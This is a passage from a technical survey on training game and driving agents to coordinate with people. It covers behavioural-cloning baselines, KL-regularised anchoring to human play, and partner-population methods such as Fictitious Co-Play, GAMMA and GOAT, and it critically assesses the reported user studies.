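A best response also needn't act like a person. In the two-player game, the best response trained with the small clone had a cross-entropy loss of 10.8 when predicting human moves, while the clone's loss was 0.86. Guessing evenly among 20 moves would give a loss of 3.0. The agent had learned to work with human-like partners, but it gave very low probabilities to many of the moves people make.

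### Why researchers still use it as a baseline

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) named the recipe "behavioral cloning play" and found that agents trained with many simulated partners scored higher with people than agents trained this way. Researchers still compare new methods with behavioral cloning play, partly because it is simple and the Overcooked recordings and code are public. It also shows what a single human model can contribute on its own. When Hu and colleagues tested it with people in Hanabi, its overall score didn't differ significantly from that of their more elaborate agent.

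The recipe also lets researchers change the agent while keeping its partner the same. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) trained a standard agent and a two-level agent with the same kind of clone. The two-level agent uses one network to choose the next job, such as fetching a dish, and another to choose the movements. In tests with 47 people, the two-level agent scored significantly higher overall, and people preferred it in 58% of comparisons.

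The same study shows how narrow the standard agent's skills can be. The agent averaged 103 points across the five kitchens with a mix of test partners, but 11 when the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired it with a copy of itself. Those two scores aren't directly comparable because both the partners and the kitchens changed, but the two-level agent scored 112 in the altered kitchens.

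Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent with a population of simulated partners. People rated the clone-trained agents better on every question, although those agents generally scored lower. Training with human behaviour may make an agent more pleasant to work with, but different groups of people rated the two sets of agents, so the groups may have used the rating scale differently.

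*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested agents with 73 people in 2026. It used clones only as test partners and compared its method only with others that train without human data, so we can't tell from its results whether a best response to a clone would have done better or worse with the same people.

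## Keeping the agent close to human play

A best response to a clone can rely on the clone's reactions to moves that people rarely make. One remedy is to train the agent for a high score but penalise it for departing from an *anchor policy*, usually a clone of human play. The clone then need not be the agent's training partner, though some methods use it as both.

The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence. If τ is the anchor policy and π is the agent's policy, the divergence in a given situation is

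KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the agent often takes actions to which the anchor gives little probability.

### The piKL rule

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added this penalty to search, where a program looks ahead before it moves. Suppose the search estimates that action a will lead to a return of Q(a). Their method, piKL, looks for the policy that maximizes

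Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means that you still have to divide each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a Hanabi clone gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the search estimates their final scores as 20, 21 and 22. Only the differences between the scores matter, so we can subtract 20 from each. With λ = 5, the three results are 0.7, 0.2 × e^0.2 = 0.244 and 0.1 × e^0.4 = 0.149. Dividing each by their sum, 1.093, gives the second row of the table.

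| Policy | First move (20) | Second move (21) | Third move (22) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20.4 |
| λ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 20.5 |
| λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 21.0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 22.0 |

In cooperative games, a greedy version works better in practice. It always takes the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a). In this example, it takes the third move if λ is below about 1.03 and the first move otherwise. An action people almost never take needs a much bigger advantage. If the clone gives a strange hint a probability of 0.0001, then with λ = 1 the hint has to be worth nearly 9 points more than the first move. This makes it hard for the agent to adopt a private code.

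Jacob and colleagues developed the method mainly for the board game Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it outscored search without a penalty by about 5% and predicted human moves better. The penalty probably helped because the search applied it to the other players too, which made its predictions of their moves more accurate.

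### Three steps for Hanabi

Hu and colleagues used the rule to build better human models for Hanabi, train an agent as a best response to those models, and choose the agent's moves during play.

**Human models at several skill levels.** Clones often fail to match strong players, who plan ahead. Search can supply the planning, and λ then adjusts the skill level. Jacob and colleagues found some evidence for this in chess. Regularised search raised the accuracy of predicting players rated around 1,900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1,100. The best penalty was also weaker for the stronger players.

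Hu and colleagues therefore generated 250,000 Hanabi games in which both players searched before every move, with the original clone as the anchor. Each player's λ was close to 1, 2, 5 or 10. For each decision, the program sampled hands the player might be holding and played out 10,000 simulated games. Generating the data took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with λ as an extra input.

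The new model averages from 21.8 points at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1 when paired with itself, compared with 19.7 for the original clone. Even the weakest setting plays far better than the average person in the recordings, so the new model probably represents beginners badly.

The agent then learned a regularised best response to this model, whose λ setting changed from game to game. It used Q-learning, which estimates each action's return by assuming that the agent will choose its best action next. Hu and colleagues changed "best" to mean the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. At this setting, the strange hint from the earlier example needs an advantage of only about 0.9 points to be chosen, so the penalty mostly matters when actions have similar values, where it favours the more human move.

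Hu and colleagues suspected the ordinary best response to the original clone of overfitting. It scored 3.5 points more with the clone than the clone scores with itself. The regularised agent scored only 0.7 to 1.2 points more with its partners than they scored with themselves. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a weaker partner also leaves more room for real improvement.

Real partners can still create situations that did not occur in training, where the agent's network may choose a terrible move. The finished agent therefore runs a regularised search before each move, using 5,000 simulated games. The anchor is now the best response, and λ = 2 keeps the search close to it unless the estimated scores differ a lot. If the best response gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, the greedy rule picks the second only if its estimated score is nearly 6 points higher. Searching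 a few turns ahead can often detect a blunder of that size.

### The Hanabi agent with people

In the first study, the 56 testers each played with a human expert, the ordinary best response and the three-step agent, in random order. Random usernames hid which partner was which, and both agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't identify them as agents.

The testers averaged 17.2 points with the three-step agent, 16.7 with the ordinary best response and 14.5 with the human experts. The difference between the two agents was not significant, and most of it came from one tester who had just learned the rules and scored 20 with the three-step agent. Without the study's two newcomers, the agents' averages differed by 0.1 points.

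Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent outperformed the human experts, but they report no significance test. If we treat the averages as independent, the 2.6-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, below the roughly 2 usually needed for significance. A test comparing each tester's own games could be more sensitive.

The three-step agent did slightly worse than the ordinary best response with beginners and intermediate players, but with experts it scored 19.3, compared with 16.9 for the ordinary best response. With only 14 experts, this difference was too uncertain to rely on. But it fits the way Hu and colleagues built their human models, which represent good players better than weak ones.

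They therefore ran a second study, in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Ordinary best response | Three-step agent | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.21 | 22.23 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

Neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The published standard errors match these p-values only if the tests were one-sided, which test just for an advantage of the three-step agent. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The results are therefore weak evidence that the three-step agent is better. Hu and colleagues couldn't test versions that left out one of the steps, so we can't tell which steps helped.

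### Self-play with a human anchor

The penalty can also be part of self-play, which then needs no separate human model as a partner. Dizdarević and colleagues made their Hanabi proxies this way, because their clones lost all three lives too often to be useful test partners. Each proxy started with a clone's weights and trained with copies of itself, while a frozen copy of the clone served as the anchor. The loss was

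L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_PPO(θ) + λ · KL(τ ‖ π_θ)

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. The researchers set λ to 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

This KL divergence reverses the order of the anchor and the agent used in piKL. Suppose people choose equally between two moves and the agent takes one of them 99% of the time. The penalty is 1.61, compared with 0.64 for piKL's version. But if the agent takes a move half the time that people make once in a thousand turns, the penalty is 0.69, compared with 2.76 for piKL's. So this version mainly stops the agent from dropping moves that people make, while piKL's mainly stops it from adding moves that people rarely make. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their experiments.

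The training algorithm calculates the penalty in the situations the agent reaches through its own play, so the penalty also restrains the agent in situations that the recordings don't cover. But the anchor's predictions may be poor there.

The table gives averages for the two clones and two proxies of each kind.

| | Two players, clones | Two players, proxies | Three players, clones | Three players, proxies |
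|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with itself | 19.3 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 21.0 |
| Zero-score games | 15% | 0.1% | 71% | 0.3% |
| Human moves predicted correctly | 67% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The proxies almost never lose all their lives, but they predict human moves less well than the clones do. Correcting the clones' fatal mistakes probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, since the recorded players seldom made such mistakes. The proxies must sometimes be choosing moves that people wouldn't, especially in three-player games.

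Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies' behaviour with the recordings on two measures. The first is how much a player knows about the cards they play, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both colour and number). The second is how often a player gives a hint when a hint token is available. In two-player games, people averaged 0.44 on the first and 0.47 on the second, and the proxies were within 0.02 of both. In three-player games, the differences were at most 0.03. These are coarse checks, because a team using a private code could give just as many hints.

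In a move-by-move review of one game between proxies, 88% of the moves followed the conventions of the recorded players. The mistakes were often recognisable, such as a hint that would have been right in a slightly different position. But one proxy failed three times to play a blue 3 that its partner had marked as playable.

To test whether the penalty was necessary, the researchers trained agents from the same clones with λ = 0. The agents quickly lost their skill, even with copies of themselves, and had not recovered by the end of training. The three-player agent averaged 4.0 points with itself and 6.9 with proxies. The clone it started from scored 7.2 with itself and 18.9 with two proxies, so training without the penalty had erased conventions that the clone followed.

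This collapse depended partly on the training settings. In another experiment with different settings, an unregularised two-player agent outscored its clone when each played with a copy of itself, but did poorly when the two played together. So self-play without the penalty can produce a skilled agent, but not necessarily one that keeps the conventions.

### Driving among recorded drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used the same loss to train driving agents, with λ = 0.06. Their clone learned from 200 nine-second traffic scenes (30 minutes in total) recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The agents then practised in those scenes, with copies of the same policy controlling every vehicle. They received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and no other reward, so any other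 human driving habits had to come from the anchor.

The regularised agents reached their destination 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time when they drove among copies of themselves in the training scenes. Ordinary self-play agents did about as well, with 93% and 4%. The two groups differed when the other vehicles followed the paths of recorded human drivers. The table shows results in 10,000 new scenes.

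| Agent | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Ordinary self-play | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Regularised self-play | 76% | 15% | 9% |

The regularised agents kept more distance from other vehicles. Their collision rate includes some accidents that no driver could have prevented, because recorded cars follow their paths even if another car is in the way.

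Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, replaced the small clone with a large pretrained model of traffic that sees the whole scene. They measured realism with a standard score that compares simulated vehicles' speeds, distances and positions on the road with those of recorded drivers. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, self-play anchored to a small clone scored 0.716, and their method scored 0.741. The large model scored 0.766, but the agent trained with their method is about 50 times smaller and runs about 10 times faster.

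They also tried rewarding the agent whenever it took an action that the large model considered likely. This improved realism only a little, whereas the KL penalty clearly improved it. The reward pushes the agent towards the single most likely action, but human drivers vary, and the penalty preserves more of that variety. The realism score also has flaws. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and an agent that drove safely straight on got a low score.

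In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to small clones but trained the agent for much longer, for 20 billion timesteps, or about 63 years of driving. A faster simulator let them do this in 15 hours on one graphics processor. Among recorded drivers, an agent with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for ordinary self-play and 1.6% for a pure imitation model trained on 52 days of driving.

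Regularisation also changed how the agents drove. Ordinary self-play agents rushed to their destinations, because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it comes. They took 38 timesteps on average, compared with 64 for regularised agents. Among the collisions that still happened, the share with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. But in the 200 hardest scenes, regularised agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. None of these driving studies used live human drivers, so they don't show how people would respond to the agents.

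### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A value of λ that works in one task may not work in another. In piKL, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. The effect of λ in the PPO loss also depends on the size of the rewards, but its values aren't comparable with piKL's. The driving studies that report λ all use values between 0.06 and 0.08, which may work partly because their rewards are so similar.

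Theory gives little help in choosing λ. Jacob and colleagues prove that with enough search, the divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. In the example with three Hanabi moves, taking D as 22 and λ as 1 gives a limit of 22, but the actual divergence is only 0.34.

Researchers therefore try several values. Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight two-player agents from one clone that predicted 67% of human moves. The table shows six of these agents.

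| λ | Perfect games with itself | Zero-score games with itself | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.08 | 27% | 0% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 36% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 31% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 23% | 2.3% | 67% |

With λ at 0 or 0.01, the agents coordinated badly with the clone, even though they outscored it when each played with a copy of itself. At 0.70, some of the clone's fatal mistakes came back. Values around 0.2 seem a good compromise for a human proxy, which has to play well and resemble people.

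An agent that only has to be a good teammate might do better with a smaller penalty. Hu and colleagues assumed this when they used λ between 1 and 10 to model people but 0.1 to train their best response. The best test would be to try each setting with real people, but that would take far more games than either of their studies had.

### When the anchor is poor

A poor anchor can still be useful because reinforcement learning corrects some of its faults. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this by training anchors on different amounts of driving data. A drive is clean if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

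| Human driving data | Clean drives, anchor alone | Clean drives, agent | Collisions the agent caused | Agent left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The 30-minute anchor fails in nearly two-thirds of its own drives, but anchoring the agent to it still cuts the collisions the agent causes to a third. The 10-minute anchor also reduces these collisions, but the agent then completes fewer clean drives than an agent with no anchor. Every anchor makes the agent leave the road more often.

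Cornelisse and Vinitsky had seen a similar problem. Because of errors in the data, replaying the recorded drivers' actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time. Their agents ignored most of these bad actions, but left the road more often as λ increased.

Chang and colleagues likewise found that an anchor with a realism score of only 0.636 produced an agent that scored 0.732, almost as high as with their best anchors. These results suggest that an anchor for driving needs to roughly match how people drive but doesn't have to drive well.

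An anchor can also imitate people well, but people from a different place than where the agent will be used. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned drivers in Boston, who drive on the right, and tested the clone in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. The researchers then trained it by regularised self-play on maps of Singapore, with λ = 0.08 and the Boston clone as the anchor. Its success rate rose to 87–94%, and its realism score rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. An agent trained in Singapore without any clone succeeded almost every time but drove less realistically.

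Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, which the policy can learn from the map and the reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local customs that appear in neither are harder to learn. The penalty may even preserve Boston's customs instead. In the main tests, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so a shared mistake about how Singaporeans drive wouldn't necessarily cause a collision.

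Hanabi seems to depend more on a good anchor. Dizdarević and colleagues also ran regularised self-play using clones trained on only 1,000 games as anchors. The agents averaged 12.8 points with the proxies in two-player games and 14.0 in three-player games, far below the 22.8 and 20.9 that the proxies average with one another. Using such a clone as a training partner instead of an anchor produced a much better agent in the two-player game but a somewhat worse one in the three-player game.

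The two tasks probably differ in what the agent has to learn from the anchor. A driving agent can learn how to get through traffic from the map and its own collisions, so it needs the anchor mainly to learn a normal speed and distance. In Hanabi, the agent also has to learn from the anchor what people mean by their hints. Hu and colleagues accordingly say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a lot of human data.

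More data wouldn't solve every problem with an anchor. If the anchor is a clone that averages cooks who walk clockwise with cooks who walk anticlockwise, the penalty pushes the agent towards that mixture even when its partner has clearly chosen a direction. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the anchor to each person over repeated games, which would help here, but they haven't tested it.

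## Training with many simulated partners

Nobody can build a perfect model of the person an agent will meet. Researchers can instead train the agent with many different partners, in the hope that one of them plays enough like that person. If P is the *partner population*, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest average return over its members:

J(π) = average of J(π, h) over all h in P

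An agent that trains in a ring-shaped kitchen with partners that all walk clockwise learns to walk clockwise too. If half of its partners walk counterclockwise, it does better by watching each partner's first few steps and then walking the same way. Agents trained with populations usually have a memory for this reason.

One measure of how well a population covers people comes from Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. For each person the agent might meet, take the member of the population that scores highest with them, then average those scores over people. If researchers add a new convention n, the average rises by at least

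p · [J(n, n) − max J(n, m)]

Here p is the probability that a person plays by convention n, J(n, n) is the convention's score with itself, and max J(n, m) is its score with the most compatible existing member m. Suppose a convention scores 200 with itself and at most 60 with the existing members. If 10% of people use it, adding it raises the average by at least 14 points. If nobody uses it, the guaranteed gain is zero.

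Simulated games are enough to compute both scores in the brackets, but estimating p requires data about people. Methods without human data in effect treat every convention as equally likely.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known of these methods is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished one.
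2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent as a best response to all of them, with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

The different seeds supply different conventions, and the early versions supply clumsy partners at no extra training cost.

Training with clumsy, early versions of the partners greatly improved the FCP agent's performance. In games of 540 timesteps with a human proxy, its team delivered 10.6 soups on average, compared with 4.7 when the agent was trained without them. With a partner whose network was untrained, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of self-play agents used in training from 4 to 32 also raised deliveries with the proxy, from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 raised them only to 10.8.

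Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games across the five standard kitchens. Their partners included the FCP agent, a self-play agent, a best response to a clone, and an agent from *population play*, in which 32 agents train with one another. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to every other agent, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The FCP agent used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

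But the clone-trained agent was at a disadvantage. The researchers collected only five recordings per kitchen and split them between the clone and the human proxy, so each was built from two or three. Carroll and colleagues had used about eight. The FCP agent also trained with 96 partners and the clone-trained agent with one, so the study can't separate the value of variety from the value of human data. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining the two might work better than either alone.

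### Making the partners more different

Training partners that differ only in their random seed may still leave out important kinds of behavior. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with partners that do only part of the job. Some of these partners plate and serve soups but never fetch an onion, so the agent has to fill the pots. An agent trained with PopGen's population put about five onions per game into the pots. A self-play agent put in none and did almost nothing else. Agents trained with two older kinds of population, including FCP, stuck to plating. This is probably because self-play produces agents that can do the whole job and agents that can do very little, but few specialists.

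The other older method in that test rewards the population for variety directly. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, each partner's reward at timestep t is

rₜ + α · H(π̄(· | sₜ))

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, H is its entropy, and α sets the size of the bonus. If one partner always walks clockwise and another always walks anticlockwise, their average policy is 50–50 and has an entropy of 0.69. But two partners that each choose a direction at random earn the same bonus, because the entropy of the average policy is the sum of two things: how random the partners are individually, and how much they differ.

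*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured only how much the agents differed from one another within populations of eight. On a scale where 0 means that all the agents act alike, MEP's population averaged 0.34 across the five kitchens, barely above FCP's 0.31. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, two of MEP's agents were almost identical.

Partners that act differently may not need different treatment. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two teams that divide the cooking in the same way but walk by different routes, so a member of one team could join the other without any loss. Their method, CoMeDi, therefore judges conventions by their scores. It trains them one at a time and rewards each for scoring high with itself and low with the most compatible earlier convention. This reward is the formula for the gain in coverage, with p left out.

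If agents are rewarded for scoring low with partners from other pairs, a pair can learn a *handshake* that identifies its own members. For example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place and the other picks it up. If the partner ignores the plate, the first cook ruins the game on purpose. The two pairs' conventions then look incompatible even if they divide the cooking in exactly the same way.

CoMeDi discourages sabotage with *mixed play*. A practice game begins with moves drawn from both kinds of pairing, then switches without notice to self-play, where the agents earn the normal reward. An agent that has just seen a stranger's moves may still have to cooperate, so it no longer benefits from sabotage.

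In the final stage, CoMeDi trains one agent to do well in self-play while also imitating the actions of every convention in the set. In a study where people played Overcooked with the agents, this agent scored significantly higher than both a self-play agent and one trained for differences in actions, and participants rated it higher. Sarkar and colleagues also report that it surpassed human-level performance.

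The partner population in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* had a lower diversity score than CoMeDi's (0.30 against 0.43), yet the agent trained with it scored higher with people. A high diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee a good teammate. The comparison doesn't show that diversity is unimportant, however, because the higher-scoring agent had also practised in many kitchens.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

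In Hanabi, two players could agree on so many private codes that no population of simulated partners could cover them all. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent not to rely on any code.

Suppose a teammate points at one of your cards and says it is green. You now know its colour. If the two of you have agreed to point only at cards that fit on a stack, you also know that you can play it. Off-belief learning keeps the first kind of information and discards the second. On each turn, the agent

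1. works out which hands are possible, as if all past moves had come from a fixed policy π₀, such as one that moves at random;
2. chooses its move as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

A player who moves at random is equally likely to give a hint whatever the cards are, so the hint conveys only its literal content. An agent trained as an ordinary best response to a random player would rarely give hints, since it would expect its teammate to waste them. An off-belief agent instead expects its teammate to act sensibly on the information, so it learns which facts are worth sharing.

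Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ if the agent always keeps a fixed, small amount of randomness in its choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible policies, apart from training errors.

Researchers can repeat the process, with π₁ as the new assumption about past moves. The new agent then infers something from its teammate's choice to give a hint. Suppose 30% of cards like the one in the agent's hand are playable, and a level-one player is three times as likely to point at a playable card as at any other. After the hint, the new agent puts the probability that its card is playable at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, while a level-one agent would leave it at 30%.

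The level-one agent averages about 21 points when playing with itself, without any conventions, and higher levels play better than level one when paired with a clone of human players. But this kind of reasoning can't reveal a custom that a particular group of players happens to use. It also helps little in the standard Overcooked kitchens, because both cooks see everything.

### GAMMA's generative model of partners

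A population contains a limited set of simulated partners, and the people an agent meets may behave in ways that fall between them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this set with a model that can generate new partners. Like MIMIC, its method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, but GAMMA compresses a player's behaviour instead of a description of it.

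The encoder takes a recording τ and outputs a spread of possible codes z, each a list of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from the code and from what has happened so far. Training minimizes

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | z, τ before t) + β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the loss of a clone that is given the style to copy. The second is the same penalty as in MIMIC, and it lets the program draw new codes from a standard normal distribution.

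The possible codes form the model's *latent space*. At the start of each training game, the program draws one code and keeps it for the whole game. The decoder uses that code to play the partner while the agent learns by reinforcement learning. A code between those of two known players can produce a partner that combines their habits.

The recordings can come from people or from simulated players. For the simulated recordings, Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games between members of an existing population, such as FCP's.

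### Steering GAMMA with human recordings

In a third version, the researchers train the model on simulated games, then adjust the decoder using a small set of human recordings. They run those recordings through the encoder and average the resulting codes to get z̄. They then draw training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I), so that more of them come from the part of the latent space where the human codes are.

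This is a rough way to estimate the missing p. It moves the centre of the bell curve but keeps its width. If half the recorded people had one style and half had another, the centre would lie between the two groups, where there might be nobody. Many draws would still land near each group, however.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in Counter Circuit, using 15 recordings of about 1,200 timesteps each, and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, using 38 recordings of about 400 timesteps each. There, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can spoil a pot. With so little data, adjusting only the decoder was safer. In an early test with people in the new kitchen, this version scored 104, while one that adjusted the whole model scored 34. A larger β later fixed most of that problem.

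In the main study, 80 people played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The table shows average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | With GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter | With GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
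| MEP population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The entry of 54 and 85 in the fourth row is the ordinary best response to a clone. GAMMA raised the average in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though the gain over MEP in Counter Circuit wasn't significant (p = 0.64). GAMMA can't make up for an important strategy missing from the population. None of CoMeDi's agents learned to use tomatoes, so the generative model didn't either. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook together can permanently spoil a pot, which makes CoMeDi less likely to include both. Mixed play is probably the cause, because agents earn little reward in a game that switches to self-play after the pot is spoiled.

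The version with human recordings scored highest in both kitchens. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the best older method, but the published scores show leads of 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead isn't significant (p = 0.43).

The comparison with GAMMA trained on the MEP population alone best shows what the human recordings contributed. The difference is 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper reports no significance test for either difference, but if we treat the averages as independent, the differences are about 2.8 and 1.2 times their standard errors. Agents that used human data also trained for 150 million timesteps rather than 100 million, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

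### GOAT's search for difficult partners

Random sampling spends much of the training on partners that the agent can already handle. GOAT, which Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, introduced, adds an *adversary*, a small network that looks for codes that give the agent trouble. Each round of training works like this:

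1. The adversary picks a code, and the decoder turns it into a partner h.
2. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent π.
3. The program calculates the regret, J(h, h) − J(π, h).
4. The adversary learns to pick codes with higher regret, and the agent learns to reduce it.

Here, regret measures how much better the partner does with a copy of itself than with the agent. Suppose the adversary can choose between these three partners:

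| Partner | Score with itself | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Cooks in a familiar way | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| Cooks in an unfamiliar way | 160 | 70 | 90 |

An adversary that maximizes regret chooses competent but unfamiliar partners, whereas one that minimized the agent's score would choose partners the agent can't learn from, such as a cook who stands still in a corner. When Chaudhary and colleagues trained a version that minimized the score, its adversary stuck mostly to one region of the latent space, with partners like this, and the resulting agent scored lower with a human proxy.

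Regret alone wouldn't keep out saboteurs. A partner with a secret handshake could score 160 with itself and 0 with the agent, and the resulting regret of 160 would make it the adversary's best possible choice. The generative model prevents this. Its weights are frozen, so the adversary controls only the 16 numbers in the code, and the decoder was trained only on games in which both players were trying to cooperate, which contained no such handshakes. This protection is weaker for unusual codes, which the decoder may turn into almost anything, so GOAT penalizes the adversary for straying too far from the bell curve.

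In a user study, 40 people each played with six agents, again in Counter Circuit or Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores didn't differ significantly from those of GAMMA (p = 0.35) or MEP (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues think all three scored close to the maximum possible. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best previous method in the study. In both kitchens, it also scored higher than a best response to a clone.

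GOAT could use a generative model of people, but in this study its model learned only from simulated MEP agents. The GAMMA agent did too, so the comparison did not include the version of GAMMA that had done best with people.

The significance tests in the GOAT and GAMMA studies probably counted many related observations as if they were independent. The smallest p-values, about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ in the GOAT study and 4 × 10⁻¹¹³ in the GAMMA study, can't plausibly come from one game per person with each agent. The large differences are likely to be real, but the smaller ones are less certain than the p-values suggest.

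### State blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by making some situations costly for the partner. Suppose a cook loses points for getting close to a particular corner. The cook still wants to deliver soup, so it learns the next-best route or a different division of the work. Blocking another situation produces another competent partner with different habits. If s̃ is the blocked situation, the partner's reward is

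r − α / (distance from s̃ + ε)

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One network plays all these partners, with the blocked situation as an extra input, so researchers don't have to train a separate population. The agent itself earns the normal reward and doesn't know what is blocked. In half of its games it plays with a copy of itself, and in the other half with a blocked partner.

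Some situations are too important to block. If a cook can't go near the plates, it can't serve anything, and the agent learns little from working with it. The program therefore estimates how much each block would lower the return (ΔV) and chooses blocks with a probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). β starts at 0, which makes every block equally likely, and rises to 1 during training. When β is 1, a block that lowers the return by 3 is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen as one that lowers it by 1.

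In one game, four agents have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separate training runs settle on different ones. State blocking scored 957 in cross-play, out of a maximum of about 1,000, and the next best method, FCP, scored 236. In Counter Circuit, state blocking scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for FCP. Without the blocked partners, state blocking's score in Counter Circuit fell to 38.

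Next, 40 people played 35 one-minute games each, covering seven agents in all five standard kitchens. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen and had the fewest collisions per delivery, but its lead over the best rival was modest. Games averaged 2.9 deliveries with state blocking, 2.6 with E3T (which mixes random actions into self-play), 2.1 with MEP, and 1.4 with either FCP or GAMMA.

Kang and colleagues tuned the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, while the rival methods' published settings are the same for every kitchen. State blocking also includes E3T's random actions and its prediction of the partner's next move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. None of the seven agents had trained with human data.

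### Is human data needed?

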